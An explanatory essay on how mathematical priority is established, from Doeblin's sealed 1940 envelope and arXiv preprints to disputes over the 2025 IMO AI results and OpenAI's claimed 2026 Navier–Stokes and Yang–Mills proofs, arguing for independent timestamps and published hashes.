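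Scientists used sealed records to prove priority long before cryptographic hashes existed. In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier in the French army, sent a sealed envelope to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. He died that June. When the Academy opened the envelope in 2000, it found an early version of a central formula in the mathematics of random processes. Kiyosi Itô had independently discovered and published the formula in the meantime, but the envelope proved that Doeblin had found it first. Most mathematicians still call it Itô's formula, though some now add Doeblin's name.

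Today, mathematicians and computer scientists usually claim priority with a preprint, a paper they post online before any journal has reviewed it. The preprint server arXiv records when each version arrived and keeps the old versions, so the date comes from a third party and later edits stay visible. A company that announces a result on its own website has no independent date or public record of edits unless it arranges for them.

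A competition can provide a different kind of evidence. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had a model that solved five of the six problems:

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 19 July 2025 | 21 July 2025 |
| Score | 35 of 42 points, gold-medal level | 35 of 42 points, gold-medal level |
| Graders | Three former medallists whom OpenAI chose | The Olympiad's own coordinators |
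| Solutions published | Yes | Yes |

The dates of these results are unusually well defined because the organisers kept the problems secret until the students sat the papers on 15 and 16 July. Neither model is likely to have solved them earlier, so OpenAI's solutions probably come from a window of about four days and DeepMind's from one of about six.

OpenAI announced its result two days before DeepMind, but only DeepMind's had been officially graded. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company had waited because the organisers had asked laboratories to let experts verify the results and to let the students be recognised. OpenAI said that an organiser had asked it only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so. The two-day gap therefore reflects which request each company followed, and is almost no evidence of whose model reached the answers first.

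Official grading also has limits, because a grade applies only to the text of a solution. The organisers said they could not validate how the AI systems had produced their answers, including how much computing they used or whether humans had helped. Readers still depend on the company to tell them which checkpoint wrote a solution and how many attempts it took.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

OpenAI's announcement in September led to a dispute with Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic. The two had worked privately on the problem for about a year, with help from AI models that included OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. The Pioneer gives the dates claimed by each side:

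| Date (2026) | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | The pair obtain key results on two related sets of equations | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | The proof checker Lean verifies their first AI-generated proof | Buckmaster |
| 1 September | OpenAI starts work after hearing rumours | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster contacts an OpenAI mathematician | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents reach their result | OpenAI |
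| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI researchers | Buckmaster |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces the proof | Public |

Only the last date is supported by a public record. OpenAI's figures are consistent with each other, but that does not prove they are correct. It says the work took 88 hours, and an 88-hour period starting on 1 September, at any time after 8 a.m., would end on 5 September.

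Timestamping the pair's Lean file from 22 August would have taken a minute and would have settled when they had that proof. The best independent evidence of their progress may be the dated requests that their work with Codex and Claude left on the servers of OpenAI and Alpöge's employer.

Those requests are at the centre of the dispute. Buckmaster asked the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck whether the model had seen his private Codex prompts. By Buckmaster's account in Scientific American, Bubeck said no but would not say whether the company had trained the model on user data. Answering that would take a dated record of the training data, which OpenAI has not made public, or an auditor with access to the data, because a list of dates doesn't show what the model was trained on.

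Dates also can't show how much a rumour helped. OpenAI's agents may have found the whole argument themselves, but the company says it began work because it had heard that someone else had succeeded. Both sides also drew on an approach from earlier mathematicians. Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge built on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa into fluids under an outside force, and OpenAI's proof also uses such a force. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage their subject.

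OpenAI first described its Navier-Stokes result on a press call, when nobody could check it, and then released a write-up, a paper and a Lean version, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version does not match the paper. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Anyone dating the proof now has to specify whether they mean the one in the paper or the one in Lean.

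### Yang–Mills: a proof announced before anyone could read it

OpenAI handled its next Millennium result, on the Yang–Mills problem, differently. Part of that problem is to prove that the theory behind the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, which is hostile to OpenAI, quotes the company's dates of 9 September for a written proof and 16 October for a complete Lean version. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October and gave the files to a committee of five physicists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee accepted the proof on 10 November and published the Lean version, about a million lines of code, but not yet the 1,147-page written proof. The committee released everything else on 25 November, 30 days after the announcement.

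The committee defended the delay in its fourth statement. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but experts still have to check that it proves the theorem the company announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak", so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee argues that outside reviewers should hold such material for a short, fixed period and release it with an account of what it establishes. It also accepts that whoever applies such a rule shouldn't also set it, and promises not to delay any further releases until physicists have discussed the question.

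The critic replies in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had already publicised its claims, so the hold only kept others from challenging them. A reader commenting below the post compares the committee to a preprint server that posts the titles and abstracts of extraordinary papers but withholds the papers. Both are right about the order of events, since OpenAI announced its claims a month before the evidence came out. A check before publication protects readers only if the announcement waits too.

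Publishing a hash of the files on 26 October would have let the committee keep its review period. Readers could then have confirmed on 25 November that the files were the same and that OpenAI had not altered its submission to pass the committee's stronger tests. The only evidence for OpenAI's date of 9 September is its own statement. An independent timestamp from that month would have mattered for priority, because Alpöge and another mathematician, Ethan Sussman, were publicly posting their own work on Yang–Mills and said that they had an existence proof in four dimensions.

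The committee also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". The statement doesn't name that work, but according to Mint the proof builds on techniques that the physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. The age of Balaban's papers is not in doubt, but a timestamp can't show that a 1,147-page proof relies on them without saying so. Recognizing that takes a reader who knows the older work. The committee now plans to recruit more experts and to review the claimed proofs it receives for both correctness and fair attribution.
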